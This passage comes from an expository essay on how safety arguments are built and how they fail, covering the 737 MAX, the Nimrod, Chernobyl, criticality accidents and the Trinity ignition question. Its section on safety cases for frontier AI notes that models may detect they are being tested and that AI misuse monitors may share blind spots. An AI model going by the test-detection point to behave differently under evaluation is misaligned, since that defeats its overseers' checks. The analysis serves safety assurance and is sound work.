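Before either crash, there had been a milder warning on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when the same faulty sensor set off MCAS and the crew landed safely. A message telling pilots that the two sensors disagreed might have led mechanics to the fault, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing employees knew this, and the company had not told the airlines.

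Investigators suspected MCAS soon after the crash. Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser, and it had already decided that Boeing must change the design. Unlike the Comet's engineers, who fixed the wrong things after the first accident, the FAA and Boeing were addressing the right cause. They let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the correction.

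In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, during the thirty-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. It expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. Spread evenly, 15 crashes in that fleet come to one for every 9,600 years of aircraft service. Only 387 MAX aircraft were in service by March 2019, so on these figures the chance of another crash before July was only about 2%, which may be why waiting for the fix seemed tolerable.

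In this estimate, however, the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. If it had assumed that half would fail, the same calculation would have predicted about one more crash before July. At the time, a bad sensor was known to have set off MCAS on two flights, one of which had crashed. Two flights are far too few to establish a failure rate, but a crash on one of them would be unlikely if only one crew in a hundred failed to respond correctly. The FAA had used the first crash to find the faulty software but not to revise its assumption about pilots, on which its temporary remedy also depended.

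Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. That is true of every airliner, but it doesn't establish how reliably pilots can respond to this particular fault, and one test in Boeing's simulator six years before the first crash had given a worrying result. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes. The number of people exposed to the fault therefore kept growing until regulators grounded the fleet, even though one crash does not cause others the way one infection does.

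### The Nimrod

Boeing identified a hazard but made a bad assumption about it in its safety argument. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, missed the hazard that led to a fatal fire. On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had just refuelled in the air, and a military inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had touched a hot-air pipe, The Independent reported.

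The Nimrod's safety case had been finished only about eighteen months earlier, in March 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, with the defence firm QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009), the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". The dangerous design had been open to inspection for years. He concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risks from the hot-air duct and the in-flight refuelling equipment, and that the aircraft would not have been lost. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces that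 finding.

Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence and cynicism, but also a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. By the $3/n$ rule, even if no Nimrod had had such a fire in thirty years of steady flying, the upper bound on the fleet's fire rate would only be $3/30$ per year, or one fire every ten years. The size of the fleet does not change this figure, because more aircraft would mean more past flying without a fire but also more exposure to future fires. The refuelling equipment was also a later modification, so flights before its installation were no evidence of its safety.

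People who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to search hard for ways it could burn. The Nimrod's safety case became a "documentary rather than analytical exercise", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, and the ministry simply accepted the contractor's work. Haddon-Cave called the wider habit "paper safety". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* says he proposed replacing safety cases with short "Risk Cases", hoping to turn attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues say the ministry later reviewed that idea and rejected it.

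### Safety cases for AI

Buhl and colleagues wrote an early proposal to use safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A developer would write a safety case before a major decision such as releasing a model, an independent reviewer would assess it, and the company's board or a regulator would decide. Everyone involved would presume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

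They sketch a case that a chatbot open to anyone with a free account has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case rests on inability, meaning that the model could not do such harm even if it tried. Experts list the capabilities a model would need to cause such a disaster, and the developer's tests and outside attackers then check that this model lacks them. The case covers a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and a limited amount of further training. If the model goes beyond these limits, the developer must write a new case.

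Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. It would take about thirty million years of failure-free operation to support the figure of one in ten million, so nearly all the support has to come from the argument. But the argument depends on the experts having listed every capability that matters. Littlewood and Strigini recommend the cautious approach of counting the system as failing whenever such an assumption is false. If the experts are 99% sure that their list is complete, this method leaves a 1% chance of disaster that the case cannot rule out, however well the model does on the tests. That is far higher than one in ten million. A forgotten capability would undermine the safety case as the hot-air duct undermined the Nimrod's.

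Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Proponents justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, but this justification fails if AI developers adopt the name without the methods. Aviation engineers build the argument from the start of the design, and each hazard they find can change what they build. The AI literature concentrates on tests of a finished model, so the argument tends to be that the model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is not safe to fly merely because it did not crash in testing. They want the safety case to cover earlier choices too, such as changes to training that would limit a model's knowledge of weapons, and to continue until the system is retired.

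They also find faults in the details. One published template goes directly from the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack to the evidence, without an argument connecting them. The equivalent for the oven would be to list 3,000 successful trials of the cut-out without explaining why the cut-out and the controller could not fail together.

The success of safety cases in industry is less well established than the analogy with AI needs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also note critics' charge that safety cases give false assurance. The best reason to adopt them for AI may therefore be the quality of the reasoning they require rather than their record elsewhere.

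Companies have partly taken up the idea. By early 2026 both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches. A framework is a company's general plan for handling risk, but in a safety case the company has to argue that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting, and that following the plan would be enough to make it so.

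### The evidence that is missing

Even a developer who followed the industrial method carefully would lack much of what the oven's owner had. Nobody has thirty identical models with a year's record in the same use, because developers keep changing the models and the tools around them. The setting is also hard to define, because millions of people can ask for anything. Reliability measured on one set of inputs may not hold for another, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

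Another gap is whether the safeguards fail independently. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a second AI system monitors for misuse and alerts staff. If both systems learned from similar data, the monitor might miss the same requests that get past the first system, much as separately written programs failed on the same hard inputs. Developers can measure how often the two fail together when such failures are common. For the very rare joint failures that could kill thousands, measurement would take impossibly long, which is the same problem Butler and Finelli described.

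Buhl and colleagues grant much of this. They say that the methodology is at an early stage and that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. A developer of such a system could no longer argue that the model is unable to cause catastrophic harm, and would have to show that its safeguards hold or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause such harm. They reply that developers will make these decisions anyway, and that writing the argument down lets reviewers find weak assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. In the oven example, a reader can see at once that the whole figure depends on the cut-out being independent. Feakins and colleagues, despite their criticism, also want to improve safety cases for AI rather than abandon them.

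This is a good reason to write safety cases, though writing one does not supply the missing evidence. Under the presumption that Buhl and colleagues propose, a developer who cannot make the safety argument for a dangerous model would have to hold the model back. So the method needs a reviewer who is able and willing to refuse. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and the FAA had the power to ground the MAX when it made its estimate of fifteen crashes.

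## Nuclear critical experiments and the Chernobyl test

In a nuclear chain reaction, unlike a series of air crashes, each event can cause more, and the reaction can grow a thousandfold in less than a thousandth of a second. Physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, were still able to study such reactions by trial and error. They set off well over a thousand bursts in one small reactor, and the two that got badly out of control injured nobody.

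When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus may split (fission), releasing energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the material, some are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, and some cause further fissions. The multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. It works like $R$ in an epidemic, so $N_0$ fissions become $N_0 k^n$ after $n$ generations. If $k$ is below 1, the reaction dies out. If $k$ is exactly 1, the reaction holds steady and the material is critical. If $k$ is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. At $k = 1.01$, the number of fissions per generation grows about 21,000-fold over a thousand generations.

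Experimenters can change $k$ gradually. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, a layer of dense metal around it reflects some of them back, and water or graphite slows them down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235.

### Measuring the distance to criticality

A subcritical assembly, with $k$ below 1, cannot keep a reaction going by itself, but it does amplify neutrons from outside. Suppose a small source supplies $S$ neutrons per generation. They produce $kS$ more, which produce $k^2S$, and so on:

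$$S(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{S}{1-k}$$

The amplification is therefore $M = 1/(1-k)$. It is 10 at $k = 0.9$ and 100 at $k = 0.99$, and it rises without limit as $k$ approaches 1. Experimenters plot $1/M$ instead of $M$ because it equals $1-k$, which falls to zero at criticality. After each step, they draw a line through the last two points and extend it to zero to estimate where criticality will occur. They do not need to know the strength of the source, because they can use the initial count rate divided by the current one in place of $1/M$. The US Department of Energy's handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) uses this ratio.

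Students in Dresden practise this on a training reactor whose core comes in two halves. They raise the lower half towards the upper one in steps. According to TU Dresden's *Critical Experiment* (2015), $k$ is 0.945 when the halves are fully apart. No step may exceed 10 mm, or half the remaining distance to the predicted critical position. With invented readings, the experiment might go like this:

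| Height of lower half | Counts per second | Starting rate ÷ current rate | $k$ | Predicted critical height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 200 | 1.00 | 0.945 | |
| 10 mm | 250 | 0.80 | 0.956 | 50 mm |
| 20 mm | 345 | 0.58 | 0.968 | 46 mm |
| 30 mm | 588 | 0.34 | 0.981 | 44 mm |
| 37 mm | 1,250 | 0.16 | 0.991 | 43 mm |

The ratio fell by 0.20 in the first 10 mm. At that rate, the remaining 0.80 would take another 40 mm, so the predicted critical point is 50 mm. At 30 mm the prediction is 44 mm, so the next step can be at most 7 mm, half the remaining distance. The quantity $1-k$ shrinks in proportion to the ratio, and at 37 mm it is $0.055 \times 0.16 \approx 0.009$.

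The predictions keep falling because these points lie on a curve. Somebody who trusted the first line and went straight to 45 mm would have passed criticality on the way, which is why the half-distance rule exists. The direction of the curve depends largely on where the source and the detector are, and *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments* confirms that the method can overestimate the critical mass, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. The count rate also takes longer to settle as $k$ nears 1, so an experimenter who reads it too early gets too low a count and overestimates the margin.

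Accidents have happened when people skipped the graph or trusted bad readings. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) collects the American and Russian cases and several from other countries. At Los Alamos in April 1952, experimenters had assembled nine and then ten uranium plates and went on to eleven. Two people had independently concluded that this was safe, but both had made the same mistake. Nobody had plotted the earlier readings, as regulations required, and those readings clearly ruled out an eleventh plate. The experimenters were working by remote control, and an automatic system separated the plates, so nobody received any radiation.

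In October 1958, a team in Vinca, Yugoslavia, was raising the level of heavy water around uranium rods and wanted to stop just short of criticality. After the last step, the readings from two of their three detectors levelled off, as they should in a subcritical assembly. The third gave erratic readings, so the team disconnected it. Some minutes later, a team member smelled ozone. The two detectors still connected had reached the top of their range and stuck there while the power kept rising. One of the six people present died, and the other five had severe radiation sickness.

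### Why there is time to act

Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago took the same approach with the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1. It was their thirty-first experimental pile, and work on it began on 16 November 1942, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*. They stacked 57 layers of graphite and uranium, with strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium in slots between them. Once a day they removed the strips and measured how close the pile was to criticality. Any single strip was enough to keep it below critical, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. On 2 December, George Weil pulled out the cadmium rods on Fermi's instructions while the others watched the counters, according to the Nuclear Museum. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) compares the critical size they had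 expected with the size they observed.

This time they meant to go slightly past criticality, which was safe only because some neutrons come out late. Most, called prompt neutrons, come out at the moment of fission. About 0.65% come from unstable fragments of the split nucleus seconds or even minutes later, a delayed fraction written as $\beta = 0.0065$.

Suppose $k$ is 1.0006, a value that historical accounts often give for Chicago Pile-1. The excess, or reactivity, is then $\rho = (k-1)/k \approx 0.0006$. Without the delayed neutrons each generation would be only $1.0006 - 0.0065 = 0.9941$ times the last, so the prompt neutrons alone cannot sustain the reaction. By the formula for $M$, one delayed neutron starts a chain of about $1/0.0059 \approx 170$ fissions, and then the chain dies. Those fissions leave behind fragments that will supply about $170 \times 0.0065 \approx 1.1$ delayed neutrons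 to start new chains. The fragments decay at a rate of about $\lambda = 0.08$ per second, which means an average wait of 12.5 seconds. The reaction therefore grows by roughly 10% every 12.5 seconds. The general formula for the time it takes to grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, is

$$T = \frac{\beta - \rho}{\lambda\rho} = \frac{0.0065 - 0.0006}{0.08 \times 0.0006} \approx 123 \text{ seconds}$$

A person can notice the rise, talk it over and push a rod back in within two minutes. If all the neutrons were prompt, the growth time would be the length of one generation divided by $k-1$. A generation in a graphite pile lasts about a thousandth of a second, which gives $0.001/0.0006 \approx 1.7$ seconds. The power would then multiply by about four million billion in one minute, compared with 1.6 when some neutrons are delayed. In a solid lump of uranium metal, a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth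 of a second, and the growth time would be 17 millionths of a second.

In the formula, $T$ falls towards zero as $\rho$ approaches $\beta$, so this protection ends there. Beyond that point the material is prompt critical, and the reaction grows even without the delayed neutrons. The margin between critical and prompt critical can be very small. In one wide, shallow tank of uranium solution at Oak Ridge, another American laboratory, it was one millimetre of depth. The margin is even smaller for plutonium, because its $\beta$ is only about 0.002.

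### The two Los Alamos deaths

On 21 August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking 4.4 kg tungsten carbide bricks by hand around a 6.2 kg plutonium sphere at Los Alamos. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the sphere. He was holding the last brick over the stack when he saw from the neutron counters that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. As he drew his hand away, the brick slipped and fell onto the centre, and the assembly went past prompt critical. Daghlian pushed the brick off and took the stack apart, but he had received about 510 rem and died 28 days later. Without treatment, a dose of about 450 rem kills half the people exposed to it.

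The measurement showed Daghlian the danger before the brick was in place. But only his grip kept the assembly below criticality, and when it failed, the brick fell onto the assembly. Many later machines raised the lower part of an assembly into position, so that gravity would pull it away from the rest if anything went wrong.

Hand assembly continued after Daghlian's death. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin showed the technique to several colleagues, using the same plutonium sphere inside two beryllium half-shells. He held the upper shell with his thumb through a hole in the top and rested one edge on the tip of a screwdriver. When the shell dropped, Slotin separated the pieces, probably within half a second, but he had received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

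Los Alamos then moved these experiments to remote control, with the operators a quarter of a mile from the assembly. Radiation falls with the square of the distance, so a burst that gives 2,100 rem at one metre gives about 0.013 rem at 400 metres, and absorption by the air reduces the dose further. In the foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, Hugh Paxton, who worked at the site in its early decades, recalls that the operator exclaimed "a disaster!" during the first accidental burst. He adds that all of these bursts proved harmless at that distance.

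### Sixty accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues list sixty criticality accidents up to 1999, excluding those in large power reactors. The list may be incomplete because much of the work was secret. Critical experiments and research reactors accounted for 38 of the accidents, which killed twelve people, all of whom had been in the same room as the assembly. The other 22 happened in plants that processed uranium or plutonium, and they killed nine. Only one of the plant accidents left measurable contamination beyond the site boundary, and only one gave the public a measurable dose, which was well below the annual limit for workers.

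Criticality accidents became less frequent as plant operators learned from them. Around 1960, both the United States and Russia were having about one a year, but from the mid-1960s the rate was about one in ten years. One reason was the switch to long, thin vessels, which lose so many neutrons through their sides that the solution inside cannot easily go critical. Russian plants used almost none of these before their first accident, because wide vessels allowed more production, but by 1968 they had replaced over 95% of the old vessels. The last such accident in the United States was in 1978 and the last reported anywhere was in 1999, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020). Operators were using the iterative method, but many of the accidents they learned from exposed workers to radiation.

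The accidents stayed small mainly because heat works against the reaction. Hot metal expands and leaks more neutrons, and hot solutions form bubbles, with the same result. Let $\Delta k$ be the excess above prompt criticality, $E$ the energy released so far, and $b$ the amount by which each unit of energy lowers $k$. The excess at any moment is then $\Delta k - bE$. If one generation lasts $\ell$, the power $P$ grows as

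$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{\Delta k - bE}{\ell}\,P$$

Power is the rate at which energy comes out, so $P = dE/dt$. Dividing both sides by it gives $dP/dE = (\Delta k - bE)/\ell$, and integrating gives

$$P = \frac{1}{\ell}\left(\Delta k\,E - \tfrac{1}{2}bE^2\right)$$

The power returns to zero when $E = 2\Delta k/b$, which does not depend on the generation time $\ell$. A reaction with generations ten thousand times shorter makes a much sharper burst but releases the same total energy. The size of the accident depends on how far past prompt criticality somebody pushed the assembly and how strongly heating reduces its reactivity, not on how quickly anybody reacts.

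This simplified model fails for larger excesses, when the metal heats faster than it can expand (nuclear bombs depend on going far beyond this range). Still, Lady Godiva, the reactor that produced the thousand bursts, behaved much as physicists expected. It was a bare uranium sphere, and a normal burst lasted about a ten-thousandth of a second. In February 1957 the staff moved some material too close to the sphere. The material reflected extra neutrons into it, and the burst was twelve times the usual size. The uranium warped, and its centre came close to melting. The burst released as much energy as 1.7 pounds of high explosive, but only about 1.4% of that energy went into moving anything. The operators were a quarter of a mile away.

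An excursion could also continue until someone stopped it. At Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, an experimenter working alone in June 1997 miscopied a dimension from an old logbook, writing 265 mm instead of 205 mm. As he built the assembly, he dropped a piece of copper onto it. After the first burst, the reaction settled at about 480 watts and ran for six and a half days, until staff lifted most of the assembly away by remote control. The experimenter died within three days, but nobody else received a significant dose.

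Some of physicists' best-planned extrapolations also failed. In July 1954 they deliberately destroyed BORAX-I, a small boiling-water reactor in Idaho, expecting it to release 80 megajoules and melt about 4% of its fuel plates. It released 135 megajoules, and a steam explosion threw a one-ton mechanism about 30 feet into the air. In 1962 another group in Idaho predicted the nuclear part of a similar test very closely, but 15 milliseconds after the reaction had stopped, molten fuel flashed the water into steam and blew the core apart. Earlier, milder tests had given no sign of this. In both cases the remote site protected people from effects the calculations had missed.

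Safety rules at a Russian weapons laboratory in the Urals addressed the same problem by stating that "every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." In April 1968 two of its specialists stayed late to repeat the day's experiment with a plastic ball added to the hollow centre of the core, which they expected to make little difference. They had left the lower part of the assembly too high, and the instrument that would have let them hear the reaction building up was still off. The assembly went critical while they were standing beside it, and both died.

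### The test at Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK-1000, a design that uses graphite to slow the neutrons and boiling water to carry away the heat. On the night of 25 April 1986 its staff were preparing a test of the electricity supply. A power station that loses its outside supply needs diesel generators to run its cooling pumps, and the generators take time to start. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam would generate enough electricity to run the pumps until the generators took over.

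The test plan called for 700 megawatts of heat, out of about 3,200 at full power. The reactor had run at half power for about eleven hours when, during the final reduction, its power collapsed to 30 megawatts for reasons still unclear. Xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and the operators could not get above 200 megawatts. They decided on the spot to run the test at 200, with almost all the control rods out. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's expert group, criticises this decision more sharply than anything else the operators did.

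During the Chernobyl test, heating the core raised $k$. In an RBMK the graphite does most of the slowing, and the water mainly absorbs neutrons, so $k$ rises when water turns to steam. The extra power then makes more steam, which raises the power further. In the burst model, $b$ had become negative, and nothing then limits the energy released until the core breaks up. Later calculations found that losing all the water from a core in its usual state would add four to five times $\beta$, while prompt criticality takes only one. The design documents had given the effect of steam as negative. In normal operation other effects did outweigh the steam effect, so a small rise in power corrected itself, but at 200 megawatts with the rods out they were no longer strong enough to do so.

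At 1:23 in the morning the staff cut the steam to the turbine. The four pumps it was driving slowed down, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. Within a minute the operators started an emergency shutdown, which began lowering all the control rods into the core. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part, and when the rod was fully out, there was 1.25 metres of water below the graphite. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons and graphite absorbs very few, so the shutdown at first added reactivity in the lower part of the core. Full insertion took 18 seconds, and the reactor was destroyed before the rods were fully in.

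The IAEA group thinks the rods were probably decisive but says nobody knows for certain what began the surge. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge that night, rejects the group's claim that the high flow of water had brought boiling to the very bottom of the core. Dyatlov had his own conduct to defend, but the group itself was unsure about the state of the water there. The group also argues that the exact trigger matters little, since a failed pump or a burst pipe could have had the same effect on a reactor in this condition.

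Emergency systems had made things worse before. At Los Alamos in 1951, one lifted a uranium cylinder out of a tank so fast that the moving water swung it towards a second cylinder. In the shallow tank at Oak Ridge in 1956, a falling cadmium sheet probably raised waves that briefly heaped the solution into a more dangerous shape. Both assemblies went past prompt criticality, but the people were far enough away or well enough shielded that the highest dose was 0.6 rem.

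### Warnings and a number nobody could see

Soviet engineers found the fault in the rods in 1983, three years before the accident, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes to the design, but he did not make them. He also proposed a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but nobody imposed it. The prevailing view was apparently that the conditions that would make the fault dangerous would never arise. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had shown that a local power surge could damage an RBMK, but the Chernobyl operators did not know what had caused that accident.

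The operators were supposed to watch the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorber still in the core. The minimum was 15. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin from some 4,000 measurements, and its results became unreliable during the test. The operators probably did not know the margin at the critical time. They had also learned to think of it as a way to keep the power even across the core. Nobody had told them that steam had a much stronger effect on reactivity when too few rods were in place, or that rods pulled all the way out could not stop the reactor quickly.

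*The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), the first official account, by the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, blamed the operators. The IAEA group largely accepted that judgment in 1986 but withdrew part of it six years later. For example, the group had said that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts for long, but no such rule existed, although it should have.

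The structure around the core could withstand the steam from about two burst fuel channels. If more burst at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne cover and tear open the remaining channels, which is in effect what happened. The explosion and fires released at least 5% of the radioactive core, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. Two workers died that night and 28 more people within weeks. The association, which represents the nuclear industry, also cites a United Nations finding of about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Projections of later cancer deaths are higher and are disputed.

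After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each RBMK core, sped up the emergency shutdown, and displayed the reactivity margin in the control room.

### Why fast growth did not rule out experiment

Lady Godiva's reactions grew far faster than Chernobyl's, too fast for any operator to interrupt, but the expanding metal interrupted them within a fraction of a second. At Chernobyl, the correction was too slow. The power surged within seconds, but the shutdown took 18 seconds and initially added reactivity.

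The physicists could also measure how close they were to the danger before they reached it. A subcritical assembly obeys the same equation as a critical one, so harmless readings at $k = 0.95$ provide definite information about $k = 1$. The Chernobyl staff, who were testing a turbine, took no comparable series of readings on the reactor as they moved it into a state that nobody had analysed. The theory in the design documents was also wrong about how steam would affect the reactor.

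Distance mattered as well as measurement. Daghlian died despite a correct reading, while the BORAX team made a wrong prediction but were unhurt because they were far enough away. Distance was enough to protect them because there was so little radioactive material to spread. The most energetic of the sixty accidents, at a Canadian research reactor in 1952, released about 4,000 megajoules. Chernobyl's reactor produced that much heat in under two seconds at full power, and it had been accumulating radioactive material since it started up. Its chain reaction ended when the core blew apart, as BORAX's had, but the wind then carried the radioactive material across much of Europe.

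## Two weapons tests that rested on calculation: Trinity and Castle Bravo

The experimenters at Los Alamos could approach criticality in small steps and stop short of it. A few years earlier, some physicists on the same bomb project had faced a danger they could not test this way. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Nearly four-fifths of air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made neighbouring nuclei fuse in turn, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

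The damage from such a failure would have had no upper limit, and nobody would have survived to correct the design. The safety argument therefore had to be complete before Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

### Energy gained and energy lost

The fullest version of the argument is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain its logic. Hot air can keep reacting only if fusion supplies energy faster than the air loses it. The main loss is through electrons, which at these temperatures have come loose from their nuclei. They pick up energy in collisions with nuclei and give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of keeping the reaction going. The three physicists compared the two rates:

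$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{energy lost per second}}{\text{energy gained per second}}$$

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out, but below 1 the air heats itself and the reaction can spread.

Nuclei repel each other because they all carry a positive charge, so slow ones rarely get close enough to fuse. At the lower temperatures in the calculation, the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains, but this ratio falls as the temperature rises. The lowest safety factor the three physicists found was about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees.

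That is barely more than the 1.5 that engineers require of a wing, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had already allowed for what they didn't know when they calculated it. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that nuclei with enough energy to overcome the repulsion fuse whenever they touch. They also assumed that every fusion releases as much energy as the most energetic of the likely outcomes.

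A bomb would also have to heat enough air. The fast helium nuclei that carry off much of the fusion energy travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape from a smaller fireball before transferring their energy to it. Heating the nuclei in a ball of air of that radius to 100 billion degrees takes roughly as much energy as 20,000 megatons of TNT, about a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. Hans Bethe (1946), who had led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that a bomb could heat the surrounding air to around a million degrees, which is 100,000 times too low.

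The three physicists still ended their report cautiously. They could not rule out a more complicated way for the air to burn, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. According to Wiescher and Langanke, they had overlooked a reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the conclusion about ignition, but it shows that even very good physicists can miss a reaction when they list the possible ones.

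### What they had concluded before the test

Most of the evidence about what the physicists knew in July 1945 is recollection. Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) that he had worked on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere in 1942 and found it "incredibly unlikely". Konopinski then did a much better calculation at Los Alamos, and Bethe said the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension.

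Others were less certain, at least at first. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became director of Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled that they had agreed more experiments were needed. Wiescher and Langanke say that nobody had measured the relevant fusion rates before Trinity, so physicists could not call ignition impossible. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, Teller described the physicists' assurance as "one in a million", which later measurements and calculations improved to one in many trillions. A similar figure, slightly less than one in three million, comes from the writer Pearl Buck's account of a 1959 interview with Compton, but Bethe said that she had completely misunderstood Compton.

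The missing measurements probably mattered less than they seem to, because the physicists only needed to know that nitrogen could not fuse often enough to ignite the atmosphere. Bethe gave two further reasons for confidence. First, the nuclei around a bomb move more slowly than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, so he was extending known physics to lower energies, where surprises are less likely. The main danger was a resonance, an energy at which a reaction suddenly becomes much more likely, but he allowed for the strongest possible one and still found the reaction too slow by many powers of ten. Second, stars contain the same elements at about 20 million degrees and do not explode. He called this only supplementary evidence because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars were also theoretical.

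Bethe concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but he insisted on a new analysis before anyone tested an improved one. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Because of secrecy, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered.

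### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded an experimental hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) says the designers neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. But the National Security Archive notes that the exact reason for the miscalculation is still classified.

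Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found in their official history, *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, that the yield was not a complete surprise, which makes it harder to blame the disaster that followed on an unexpected yield. Eleven days before the test, the designers had sent the test organisers a calculated upper limit of 15 megatons. The organisers' policy was to protect equipment against the likely yield but people against the largest possible one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used an even higher limit when he decided how far away aircraft had to stay. Kunkle and Ristvet think his choice may have saved lives.

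The more damaging error was in predicting fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after an explosion. The planners expected the top of the mushroom cloud to enter the stratosphere, which begins at about 60,000 feet over the test site. They assumed that particles fall about 5,000 feet an hour, so debris from the stratosphere would take at least 12 hours to come down. By then it would have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity. A 10.4-megaton test in 1952 seemed to support this. Investigators could account for only about 5% of its debris, and some of the planners' advisers believed most of the rest was trapped in the stratosphere.

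The planners therefore calculated the dangerous fallout as if it came from a column 15 miles wide that reached only the bottom of the stratosphere. They added margins by counting 12 hours of fallout instead of the usual six, including smaller particles than earlier studies had, and widening the predicted danger zone. Before the test, Navy scientists had also scaled up the fallout pattern of a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, and their estimate too put the inhabited atolls well outside the hazardous area.

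The Bravo device stood on a coral reef, and the explosion drew ten million tons of pulverised coral into the fireball. Much of it rose into the stratosphere, where the cloud was 75 miles across after ten minutes and still growing. Some of the grains that later reached Rongelap Atoll were half a millimetre across, far too coarse to stay airborne for long. Potentially lethal fallout began to reach the atoll's uninhabited northern islands, 110 miles from the explosion, within five hours. As with the Comet's pressure tests, the margins were generous but mostly did not cover what went wrong.

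Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even at the expected yield. A 7-megaton test in the same series also produced a huge stratospheric cloud, and every test in that series at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap. Both men worked for organisations with a long involvement in nuclear weapons, and measurable contamination is not necessarily dangerous, so their evidence does not settle how much harm the extra nine megatons did, though they accept that the higher yield made matters worse. They argue more convincingly against the government's original explanation, an unexpected shift in the wind, because the important winds were only about ten degrees off the forecast.

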